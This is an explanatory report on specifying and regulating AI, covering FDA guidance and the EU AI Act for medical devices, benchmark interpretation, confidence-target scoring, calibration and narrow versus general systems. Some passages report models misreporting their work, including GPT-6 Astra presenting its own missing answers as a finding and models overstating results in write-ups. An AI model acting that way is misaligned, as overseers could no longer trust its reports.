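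The draft also generally requires the lower end of the confidence interval to meet a criterion such as "at least 85%", because an estimate alone does not account for chance. This requirement was unclear when IDx-DR's sensitivity was reported as 87%. The agency can still weigh other evidence, and it cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device after the device had missed its own criterion.

Makers should report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. The FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It warns that a model can learn a false association when patients from different groups come from different hospitals. For example, if most patients from one group came from a cancer centre, the model may treat belonging to that group as a sign of cancer.

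These subgroup results don't have to be statistically conclusive unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group. The study needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each group. Suppose a skin-cancer study includes 30 melanomas on dark skin and the system finds 27. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A hospital with many dark-skinned patients would need a larger study before relying on that figure.

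The draft's advice on rejected images is stronger. It imagines two phone-based devices for skin disease that use the same diagnostic model, but device A rejects more photographs as poor quality. Here is the comparison with invented numbers:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas photographed | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs rejected | 20 | 5 |
| Melanomas found among accepted photographs | 76 of 80 (95%) | 84 of 95 (88%) |
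| Melanomas found if every rejection counts as a miss | 76% | 84% |

Device A looks better only because it rejected the difficult cases. The FDA recommends that makers report the share of rejected images and run this worst-case analysis, which many of the eye-screening studies left out.

### Confidence, labels and monitoring

The draft covers calibration only lightly. Under the draft, makers should explain how they chose any threshold and whether they calibrated the model's output. For devices that give a continuous risk score, it lists calibration plots and decision curves among possible evaluation methods. It also recommends providing information on the uncertainty of outputs, and suggests testing whether the device gives the same answer when someone repeats a measurement. A repeatable system can still be poorly calibrated, for example if it reports 90% confidence every time but is right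 only half the time.

The draft sets no limit on calibration error, and it doesn't tell makers which uncertain cases the device should pass to a person. A maker could follow the draft closely and still sell a device that always gives a definite answer.

The label should describe the inputs, the outputs, the test results with confidence intervals, and known limitations, such as a rare form of the disease that barely appeared in the training data. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, the label should give the performance at each setting. Users should also be able to tell which setting is active. The FDA adds that disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it. For example, a warning that a system often misses melanoma on dark skin doesn't make it safe for those patients.

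Makers may also need to test whether people understand the device. When a user's mistake could cause serious harm, the agency expects a formal study with intended users. For other devices, it suggests checking whether people correctly receive, interpret and apply the information. That information includes heat maps and other explanations of a model's output, which, according to the draft, can seriously mislead users.

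The recommendations on monitoring are weaker. The draft says that a model's performance can decline as patients, equipment or users change, and that people are less likely to notice this when a process is highly automated. It describes a plan for detecting such changes and telling users about them. But for devices on the 510(k) route, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in the submission unless the rules for that type of device do. Makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual loss of calibration might not trigger a report.

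### Triage, assistance and autonomous diagnosis

The same software needs different evidence depending on what its maker claims it does:

| Claimed use | Effect of a missed cancer | Evidence that fits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Triage: move suspicious images to the front of the queue | The image waits its turn, and a doctor still reads it | The system's own accuracy, and how much sooner doctors read urgent cases |
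| Assistance: advise a doctor who decides | The doctor may be falsely reassured | A comparison of doctors with and without the system |
| Autonomous diagnosis: decide without a doctor | The patient goes home | Accuracy in the hands of the intended operators, counting patients who get no result |

The draft uses medical images to explain the difference between a standalone test and a reader study. A standalone test compares the system's answers with the truth. A reader study measures how well doctors do with and without the system, and is usually the main evidence for a device that assists them.

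Suppose a system finds 92% of melanomas by itself. Doctors find 80% unaided and 83% with its help, because they dismiss many of its correct alerts. The benefit of assistance is then three percentage points. The 92% figure matters if the maker claims the system can work autonomously, but the maker would also have to show that nurses or other operators can take usable photographs.

Triage can delay a diagnosis, although it seems the safest use to claim because a doctor eventually reads every image. Moving some patients forward moves others back, so a cancer the system misses may wait longer than it would have without the system. If a busy clinic stops reading the end of the queue carefully, it is using a triage tool as an autonomous one without the evidence for that use.

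The FDA is considering a more general version of this comparison for devices built on generative AI, which produces text or other content. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper in August, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the paper's approach "competency-based". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the framework's two scales, which are how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that structure but wants it refined.

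The FDA's paper doesn't change any requirements yet. It is neither draft nor final guidance, as Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Decision support that escapes review

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises doctors isn't legally a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to tell whether their software is a device.

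In 2022, the FDA interpreted these conditions to mean that exempt software had to offer a list of options. In its 2026 revision, the agency says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) calls this the most consequential change in the revision.

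The change is sensible because a developer shouldn't have to add bad options to a list to avoid regulation. But the exemption still depends on doctors checking the reasoning, and a busy doctor may not review a recommendation even when it's possible to do so. Automation bias affects even very experienced radiologists. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore ask for the same evidence of accuracy it would expect for a device, since the FDA won't have reviewed any.

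### Changes planned in advance

AI developers often want to retrain a model after launch, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve specified changes in advance. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and updated it in August 2025.

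A plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes, which must be specific, limited and verifiable, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). The second sets out how the maker will develop and test each change, with acceptance criteria. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If a change isn't in the plan, or fails the plan's tests, the maker must file a new submission.

For example, a plan could allow a skin-lesion system to work with a second phone model if a test on at least 200 melanomas shows that the lower confidence limit for sensitivity is still above 85%. The plan couldn't allow sales to patients for home use, because that would be a new intended use. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no comparable test for updates to the company's prescribing system.

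These plans are the closest the US rules come to a full capability specification, because each specifies the change, the test and the consequence of failing. Their main weakness is that when the same test data are reused over several rounds of retraining, a model can pass partly because its developers have learned what the data contain. A good plan therefore requires fresh test cases for each update.

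### The EU AI Act

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under EU device law. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs this assessment, so most diagnostic AI is high-risk and its maker has to comply with both laws.

As in the US, duties under the EU AI Act depend on the system's stated use. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documents and sales material. Because all of these count, a company can't limit a product to specialists in its manual and then advertise it to everyone.

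Four articles contain most of what would go into a capability specification:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance.
- **Article 13** requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the input data it needs and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.
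- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- **Article 15** requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance over the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy level and its metrics in the instructions.

None of these articles mentions calibration or specifies which cases a system should defer. An assessor could reasonably expect the provider to check calibration if doctors rely on the system's probabilities, because Article 13 requires information that helps them interpret the output. But that depends on how the assessor reads the article. The Act also has its own version of the change control plan. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications,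 so they don't require a new assessment.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The agreement is not binding until the Parliament and the Council adopt it, and makers can find the final dates in the EU's Official Journal. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply these duties to medical devices only through later rules under device law.

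One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards. That October they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by late 2026, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without a harmonised standard for accuracy, each provider has to make its own case for what "appropriate" means.

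### Whether a person must review each decision

People disagree about whether Article 14 allows a system to clear a patient when no person looks at the image. The argument against allowing it is that people must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which they can't do if they never see the image. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, read the Act as requiring human oversight of AI decisions in health care. But they add that "overseen" still needs a definition, which might eventually allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

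The text better supports the permissive reading. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. That rule would be largely unnecessary if a person already had to review every decision by a high-risk system. No court has settled the question for medical devices, since the duties don't apply to them yet.

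Oversight without individual review could resemble what EU device law has already allowed for chest X-rays. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such systems. The pooled sensitivity was 97.8%, and the share of images sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. They conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use but rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

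That conclusion is too confident. The system that sorted 99.8% of images missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. The review's main real-world study, by some of the same researchers in Moscow, reports 290 misses among 575,549 images and a sensitivity of 99.9%. But it counts every image the AI passed to a radiologist as abnormal, which is 45% of the images. The review cites abnormality rates of 1% to 20%. If the true rate was 10%, 290 misses would mean a sensitivity of 99.5%, and if it was 1%, about 95%.

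Vasilev and colleagues also propose having two AI systems check each image, with a radiologist reviewing it unless both classify it as normal. This could catch some errors, but it wouldn't by itself satisfy Article 14, which requires oversight by people. A hospital could meet the permissive reading by having radiologists check a random sample of cleared images, naming someone who can stop the system, and setting the miss rate at which that person must stop it.

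In mammography, the legal question has a limited effect on radiologists' time. Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend 9% of their working time reading screening images. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that time, and replacing the second as well could save at most the other half. If AI raised the share of women recalled from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take more time than replacing one reader saves.

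EU data protection law also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. A screening programme that lets AI clear women without human review may therefore need their consent or a specific national law, even if Article 14 of the AI Act permits this.

### An imagined skin-lesion system

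Consider a system for general practices. A nurse photographs a mole with a phone and a magnifying lens, and the software answers "refer urgently", "no referral needed" or "no result". A dermatologist sees the patients it refers, but nobody checks the ones it clears. Because it analyses images, the US exemption for decision support can't apply. These are the main things each regime would have its maker specify:

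| Part | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Patients, nurses' training, clinic setting, degree of automation | The same context in the manual and adverts, plus foreseeable misuse, such as patients checking their own moles |
| Operating conditions | Compatible phones and lenses, how to take the photograph | Required input data, and circumstances that reduce accuracy |
| Acceptance criteria | Goals for sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals and results by subgroup | Metrics and thresholds set before testing, and a declared level of accuracy |
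| Confidence output | How the maker chose the threshold, and any calibration | Information that helps nurses interpret the answer |
| Deferral rule | Share of photographs rejected, and a worst-case analysis | A way for people to disregard or reverse an answer |
| Receiver | Evidence that nurses understand each answer, including "no result" | Oversight measures, which the clinic assigns to trained people |
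| Monitoring | A plan, if the device type requires it or the maker relies on it to control risk | Automatic logs and a plan for monitoring after launch |

The FDA draft is more specific than the Act about testing. It would also require the maker to account for patients with several moles, because photographs from one person aren't independent. If 500 patients each have four moles and results for moles on the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 photographs provide about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. The Act is stronger on monitoring and misuse, and its requirements will be binding once they apply.

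Neither the US nor the European rules would require the maker to limit the system's calibration error or have it refer borderline moles to a dermatologist. They also don't specify how soon a dermatologist must see a referred patient, or what happens when the system refers more patients than the local clinic can examine. The practice and the clinic would have to agree on those points themselves.

### Who should set the thresholds

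Critics can fairly object that both regimes let manufacturers choose their own performance thresholds. A company has an incentive to choose thresholds it already knows it can meet, and SMIRK's developers confirmed that their system could meet most of the thresholds before adopting them. Even the FDA's special controls for eye screening set no minimum sensitivity.

The maker's choice of criterion isn't final. The FDA asks for a clinical justification and can refuse a weak one, and independent assessors review most medical AI in Europe. Fixing the criterion in advance also stops a company from lowering it after seeing the results. But review is a safeguard only if assessors have grounds to reject a figure, and the word "appropriate" gives them few.

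The opposite criticism is that a single legal threshold would be wrong for most uses. Suppose the law required every skin-lesion system to have 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A system that just met both figures would refer about 21 healthy patients for each melanoma it found in a general practice where 1% of the photographed moles are melanomas, but about two in a specialist clinic where 10% are. Hovda and colleagues make a similar point about mammography, where the right threshold may depend on how common cancer is, the women's age and breast density, the equipment and the radiologists' expertise.

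This is a good argument against one number for all medical AI, but a weaker one against a minimum for a narrow type of device with a stated use. A regulator could require any system that declares moles harmless without a doctor to miss no more than one melanoma in ten, and let makers justify stricter figures for particular settings. The danger is that makers would aim only for the minimum.

Regulators could reduce that danger by requiring the maker to publish how it derived its threshold. For the skin-lesion system, the maker would state how many unnecessary referrals it accepts for each melanoma found, who chose that number, and how common it expects melanoma to be. A practice with younger patients, or one whose nearest dermatologist has a six-month waiting list, could then see that the threshold was set for different conditions.

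## General-purpose models given narrow tasks

A general-purpose model cannot be judged against a single intended use, because one customer may use it to summarise contracts and another to answer patients' questions. Developers compare such models mainly by their scores on general tests, so a buyer with one task has to find out how well those scores predict performance on that task.

Two models with nearly the same general score can perform very differently on a particular employer's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes an index combining many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of that index, but on Epoch's tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard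 Epoch expects of its employees.

### What an index averages away

An index averages across subjects, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch's index by subject for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

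The ranking also depends on which subjects the index includes. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate to concentrate on those where the strongest models should matter most. This selection is reasonable for tracking progress, but a town council that wants help with planning applications learns little from the ranking.

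An average score also doesn't show how many tasks a model completed. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, the two best models met 65% of the items on which Epoch would grade an employee. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, each graded on 40 items. It could meet 26 items on every task and finish none of them, or it could finish six tasks perfectly and meet only 5 items on each of the other four. Both results average 65%, but an employer could hand over work only in the second case.

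The models Epoch tested were closer to the first pattern. Hong and colleagues write that any of these outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. But Fable 5.1 usually drew an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

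Results for one model, Claude Fable 5, show how much depends on what counts as success:

| Test | What counts as success | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks from 44 occupations | Score on the task | 78.6% |
| Extended version of that test, with unpublished tasks | Score on the task | 65.3% |
| Business tasks for AI agents | All five attempts succeed | 57.8% |
| Freelance projects | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | 15.8% |

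The first two figures come from Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Of the five models it lists, Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on the extended test. The public tasks may have become a poor measure of ability because developers can train on them.

The third figure is from Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*. Fable 5 solved 58% of the tasks on all five attempts, so its average success rate was between 58% and 92%, depending on how often it solved the rest. Even if the average was near 92%, Fable 5 would be too unreliable to run unattended on the other 42% of tasks. The last figure, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is up from 2.5% for the best agent when that test first appeared. The four tests use different tasks, so the stricter definitions explain only part of the decline down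 the table.

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs, distinguishes "intelligence", the ability to solve open-ended problems, from "capability", reliably meeting explicit requirements. Ball argues that seemingly subjective requirements usually become testable once someone fixes the context. Five people judging 500 outputs agreed 63% of the time when asked "Is this good medical advice?" and 85% of the time when asked whether the advice used only approved drugs and flagged reasons not to take them. Agreement reached 99% when they ran a program that checked a written policy.

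This supports writing requirements down, but the last figure is less impressive than it looks, because people running the same program will nearly always get the same result. Agreement also doesn't make the policy right, since advice that names only approved drugs can still recommend the wrong one.

### Scoring "I don't know"

A general model can respond to almost any question, so a specification for one task has to cover when the model should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary tests discourage declining. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as an invented birthday or thesis title.

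Some hallucinations originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A clinic's own referral rules are probably rare facts of the same kind.

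Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But developers want high benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for that answer. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, compared with 0 for abstaining.

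Their proposal is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0.$$

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the target. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at *t* = 0.9 it loses 9. These are the expected scores for answering:

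| Chance of being right | Usual scoring (*t* = 0) | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 1 − *t*, so Chow's threshold is *t*. The 95% threshold in the earlier example corresponds to a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer.

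The target can completely change which model looks better. When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, usual scoring | 24 | 22 |
| Points at *t* = 0.5 | −51 | −4 |
| Points at *t* = 0.9 | −651 | −212 |

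o4-mini does better under the usual scoring, but any target above about 4% reverses the order. Even the more cautious model would have scored higher at *t* = 0.5 by abstaining on every question, because fewer than half of its answers were right. The comparison at the higher targets is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the target stated. A model that is told the target could do well at any of them, but if the target is hidden, a model that suits one will do badly at another.

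### Objections to confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues accept that any target is arbitrary, because a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose do very different harm, but argue that stating one is still useful in a general test, even if someone picks it at random. For a single task, the choice is much less arbitrary, since the buyer can base the target on the consequences of errors in that task.

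High targets also make scores noisy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at *t* = 0.9 and is right 95% of the time. With five errors it scores 50, but by luck it might make only one error and score 90, or make nine and score 10. Grading mistakes have the same effect. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that exact-match grading can reject a valid answer because its phrasing is not on the accepted list. If the grader wrongly rejects three right answers, the model's score falls from 50 to 20. A test with a high target therefore needs more questions and more careful grading than an ordinary one.

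A model can also avoid every penalty by never answering, so testers should report coverage next to the score, as they would for any system that defers cases.

The most serious limitation is that real work rarely divides into right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. An AI agent may already have changed a file or sent an email before it becomes uncertain, and abstaining then leaves the job half done. The penalty would have to apply to each action that can't be undone, and the agent would need someone to ask. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a list of abilities that users need from agents, links requests for human help to the agent's tracking of its own progress.

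The value of the proposal for a general benchmark depends on whether developers adopt it. A hospital can score its own test questions this way today, without waiting for developers.

### Measurements of abstention and calibration

Instructions can change how readily a model abstains from answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a stated confidence threshold, the model tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%. That threshold would make sense if the harm of a wrong answer were only 0.63 times the benefit of a right one, which may be reasonable for a quiz but not in a clinic. When the instructions stated a higher threshold, the model abstained more often.

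A model can abstain more often and still not follow the target, a distinction *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes in its title. Suppose the target is 90%, and a model answers 800 questions on which it is right 99% of the time and 100 on which it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 94.7%, above the target, but its score is 420, and it would have scored 720 by abstaining on the 100 harder questions. Testers therefore need to check accuracy among the least confident answers the model still gives.

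General-purpose models have shown poor calibration on medical questions. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and stated an average confidence of 63%, while Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and stated 76%. No model's average confidence was more than 5.4 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so a deferral rule based on these confidence scores could barely separate the two. These models are now old, so a clinic would need to repeat the test on the version it plans to use.

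Short factual questions may also matter less than they did. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". For longer tasks, a model's assessment of its own work matters more, and that assessment still seems unreliable. In Epoch AI's November tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In another Epoch AI test, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain and overstated their results in their write-ups. If a system decides when to defer by judging its own work, overrating that work keeps the worst cases from reaching human reviewers.

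### Three sources of a confidence number

The simplest way to get a confidence number is to ask the model for one. But the model produces that number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the model's actual success rate. Training can also make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in which its probabilities were well calibrated after the first stage of training and much less so after reinforcement learning.

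A second method is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement. If seven of ten answers recommend one drug, two recommend another and one recommends no drug, agreement is 70%. For free text, a program first groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates entropy over the groups, as the mammography study did over probabilities. The entropy in the drug example is 1.16, and it would be 0 if all ten answers agreed. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times, so even full agreement doesn't prove the answer is right. The method also multiplies the computation needed, and an agent can't make the same bank payment ten times to measure agreement.

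The third method trains an estimator on past answers that people have marked right or wrong. Like CoDoC, the estimator can learn where a particular system fails, but it needs marked answers from the task and may stop working when the provider updates the model.

Farquhar and colleagues compared versions of all three in *Nature* in 2024, on questions, some of them biomedical. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.79 for agreement in meaning, 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.69 for a trained estimator. An AUROC of 0.79 means that a wrong answer outranks a right one about one time in five. The order of the three methods could differ for newer models, or for an estimator trained on thousands of cases from a single task.

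Developers can also train the model itself to give honest numbers. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. In their experiments, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse.

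A clinic also has to know what the model's confidence refers to. Quicker is a system built mainly on GPT-4o that drafts clinical guidelines by searching for studies and assessing them. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026), a commentary on Quicker, separates the strength of the medical evidence from the model's confidence that it has read the evidence correctly. A model that is almost certain the evidence for a drug is weak can report this without deferring, but it should defer when it is unsure whether it has extracted the right numbers. Extraction errors are a real risk for Quicker, since only about 72% of the numbers it extracted were correct.

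Zhang and Fu propose checking the model's confidence against repeated answers, other models or the decisions of guideline panels. They also want testers to count valid recommendations that the system withholds, because too much deferral delays care. They had no access to Quicker and didn't test these proposals.

### When average calibration fails one clinic

Even a well-calibrated general model may be badly calibrated for a particular user. Here is an invented model that states 95% confidence on 10,000 medical questions, 200 of which come from a children's kidney clinic:

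| | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Average score at *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's kidney clinic | 200 | 140 | 70% | −2.0 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 9,360 | 95.5% | 0.55 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | 0.5 |

The developer's test would show perfect calibration at this level of confidence. The clinic would still get wrong answers to three questions in ten, with no warning, because the model gives the same confidence for the clinic's questions as for everyone else's. Lowering every confidence number wouldn't help, because the model would then be too cautious for the other users.

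The clinic can detect a failure this large, and reject the model, in an afternoon by marking the model's answers on 20 of its own cases. A model that is right 70% of the time will make at least four errors in about nine such tests out of ten, while a model that is right 95% of the time will do so in fewer than one in 60. Showing that a model is right 95% of the time takes many more cases.

### A narrow system or a restricted general model

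Developers with a specification for one task can build a narrow system or restrict a general model. AI safety researchers have debated a larger version of this choice for years. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which works out options and presents them to a person who then acts, much as a map program suggests routes. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. Drexler thought these services could together do everything a general agent could, without a single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

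A common reply is that tools tend to lose to agents in competition because waiting for a person is slow and expensive, an argument the writer Gwern Branwen set out in detail. The plan in Utah to move from having physicians approve every renewal to having them review only a sample shows the same pressure. This reply is weaker against Drexler's argument than against Karnofsky's, since Drexler's services may act by themselves within their limits.

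Today's general models don't fit either picture exactly. A single model can provide thousands of services, and a call with a fixed task, no memory of other calls and few permissions behaves much like one of Drexler's services. But because the services share a model, one flaw can affect all of them at once, while separately built systems are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time.

**Testing** is easier for a narrow system. IDx-DR takes four photographs of a known kind and returns one of a few results, so testers can sample the inputs it will receive. A general model accepts any text, and small changes in wording can alter its answer. Narrow scope can also prevent hallucination, at least in a trivial case. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else.

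An organisation can get part of this benefit from a general model if it:

- fixes the model version and instructions, and repeats the tests when either changes;
- accepts only a short list of possible outputs;
- removes tools and data that the task doesn't need;
- checks firm limits, such as a maximum dose, with ordinary code.

It can also test each stage separately. Zhang and Fu suggest setting a threshold for every step of Quicker's work and stopping the system if it misses one. Overall accuracy would be nearly useless for the first step, because a program that rejected every record would be 99.49% accurate on its test set, where that share of the roughly 26,200 records was irrelevant. The share of relevant studies found is more informative, and in one data set Quicker's basic method found only about 79%.

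**Misuse** is also easier to limit in a narrow system, because a network that only grades retinal images can't write a phishing email. A general model instructed to do only that task keeps its other abilities, and someone may find a prompt that gets around the instructions. The restriction is much stronger if the surrounding software accepts only "refer", "clear" or "no result" from the model, because the user can't get any other output. This doesn't work for a chatbot, which has to produce free text to be useful.

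**Cost** depends mostly on how often the system is used. A narrow system needs its own training data, and IDx-DR's developers used more than a million image patches. A general model needs little or none, but each use may cost more. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on the test behind another general index. A guideline panel could accept that delay, but a sepsis warning that took 45 minutes might come too late.

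If a narrow system costs $2 million to build and 1 cent per case, and a general model costs $1 per case, the narrow system becomes cheaper after about 2 million cases. But Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, the general model would cost about 8 cents per case, and the break-even point would be about 30 million cases. A buyer with a fixed requirement can switch to the cheapest model that passes its test, so it gets the full benefit of falling prices, while a buyer who always wants the top-ranked model does not.

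A general model has its strongest advantage in **unexpected cases**. IDx-DR cleared some people with signs of glaucoma because its task covered only diabetic retinopathy. A general model might notice those signs, or recognise from a patient's remark that she is pregnant. But it may also improvise, as GPT-6 Astra did when it treated its own missing answers as a finding. Flexibility helps a model detect that a case is outside its task, but it is risky if the model then handles the case anyway.

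A narrow system is therefore usually the better choice for making the decision when a task is common, its inputs are predictable and the consequences are serious. A restricted general model makes more sense for rare tasks, or for work that consists mostly of reading varied text. The two can also be combined, so that the narrow system decides and the general model can only send a case to a person. The specification then has to cover the general model's false alarms. If the model wrongly refers 2% of 1,000 patients a day, the clinic needs someone to review 20 more cases a day.
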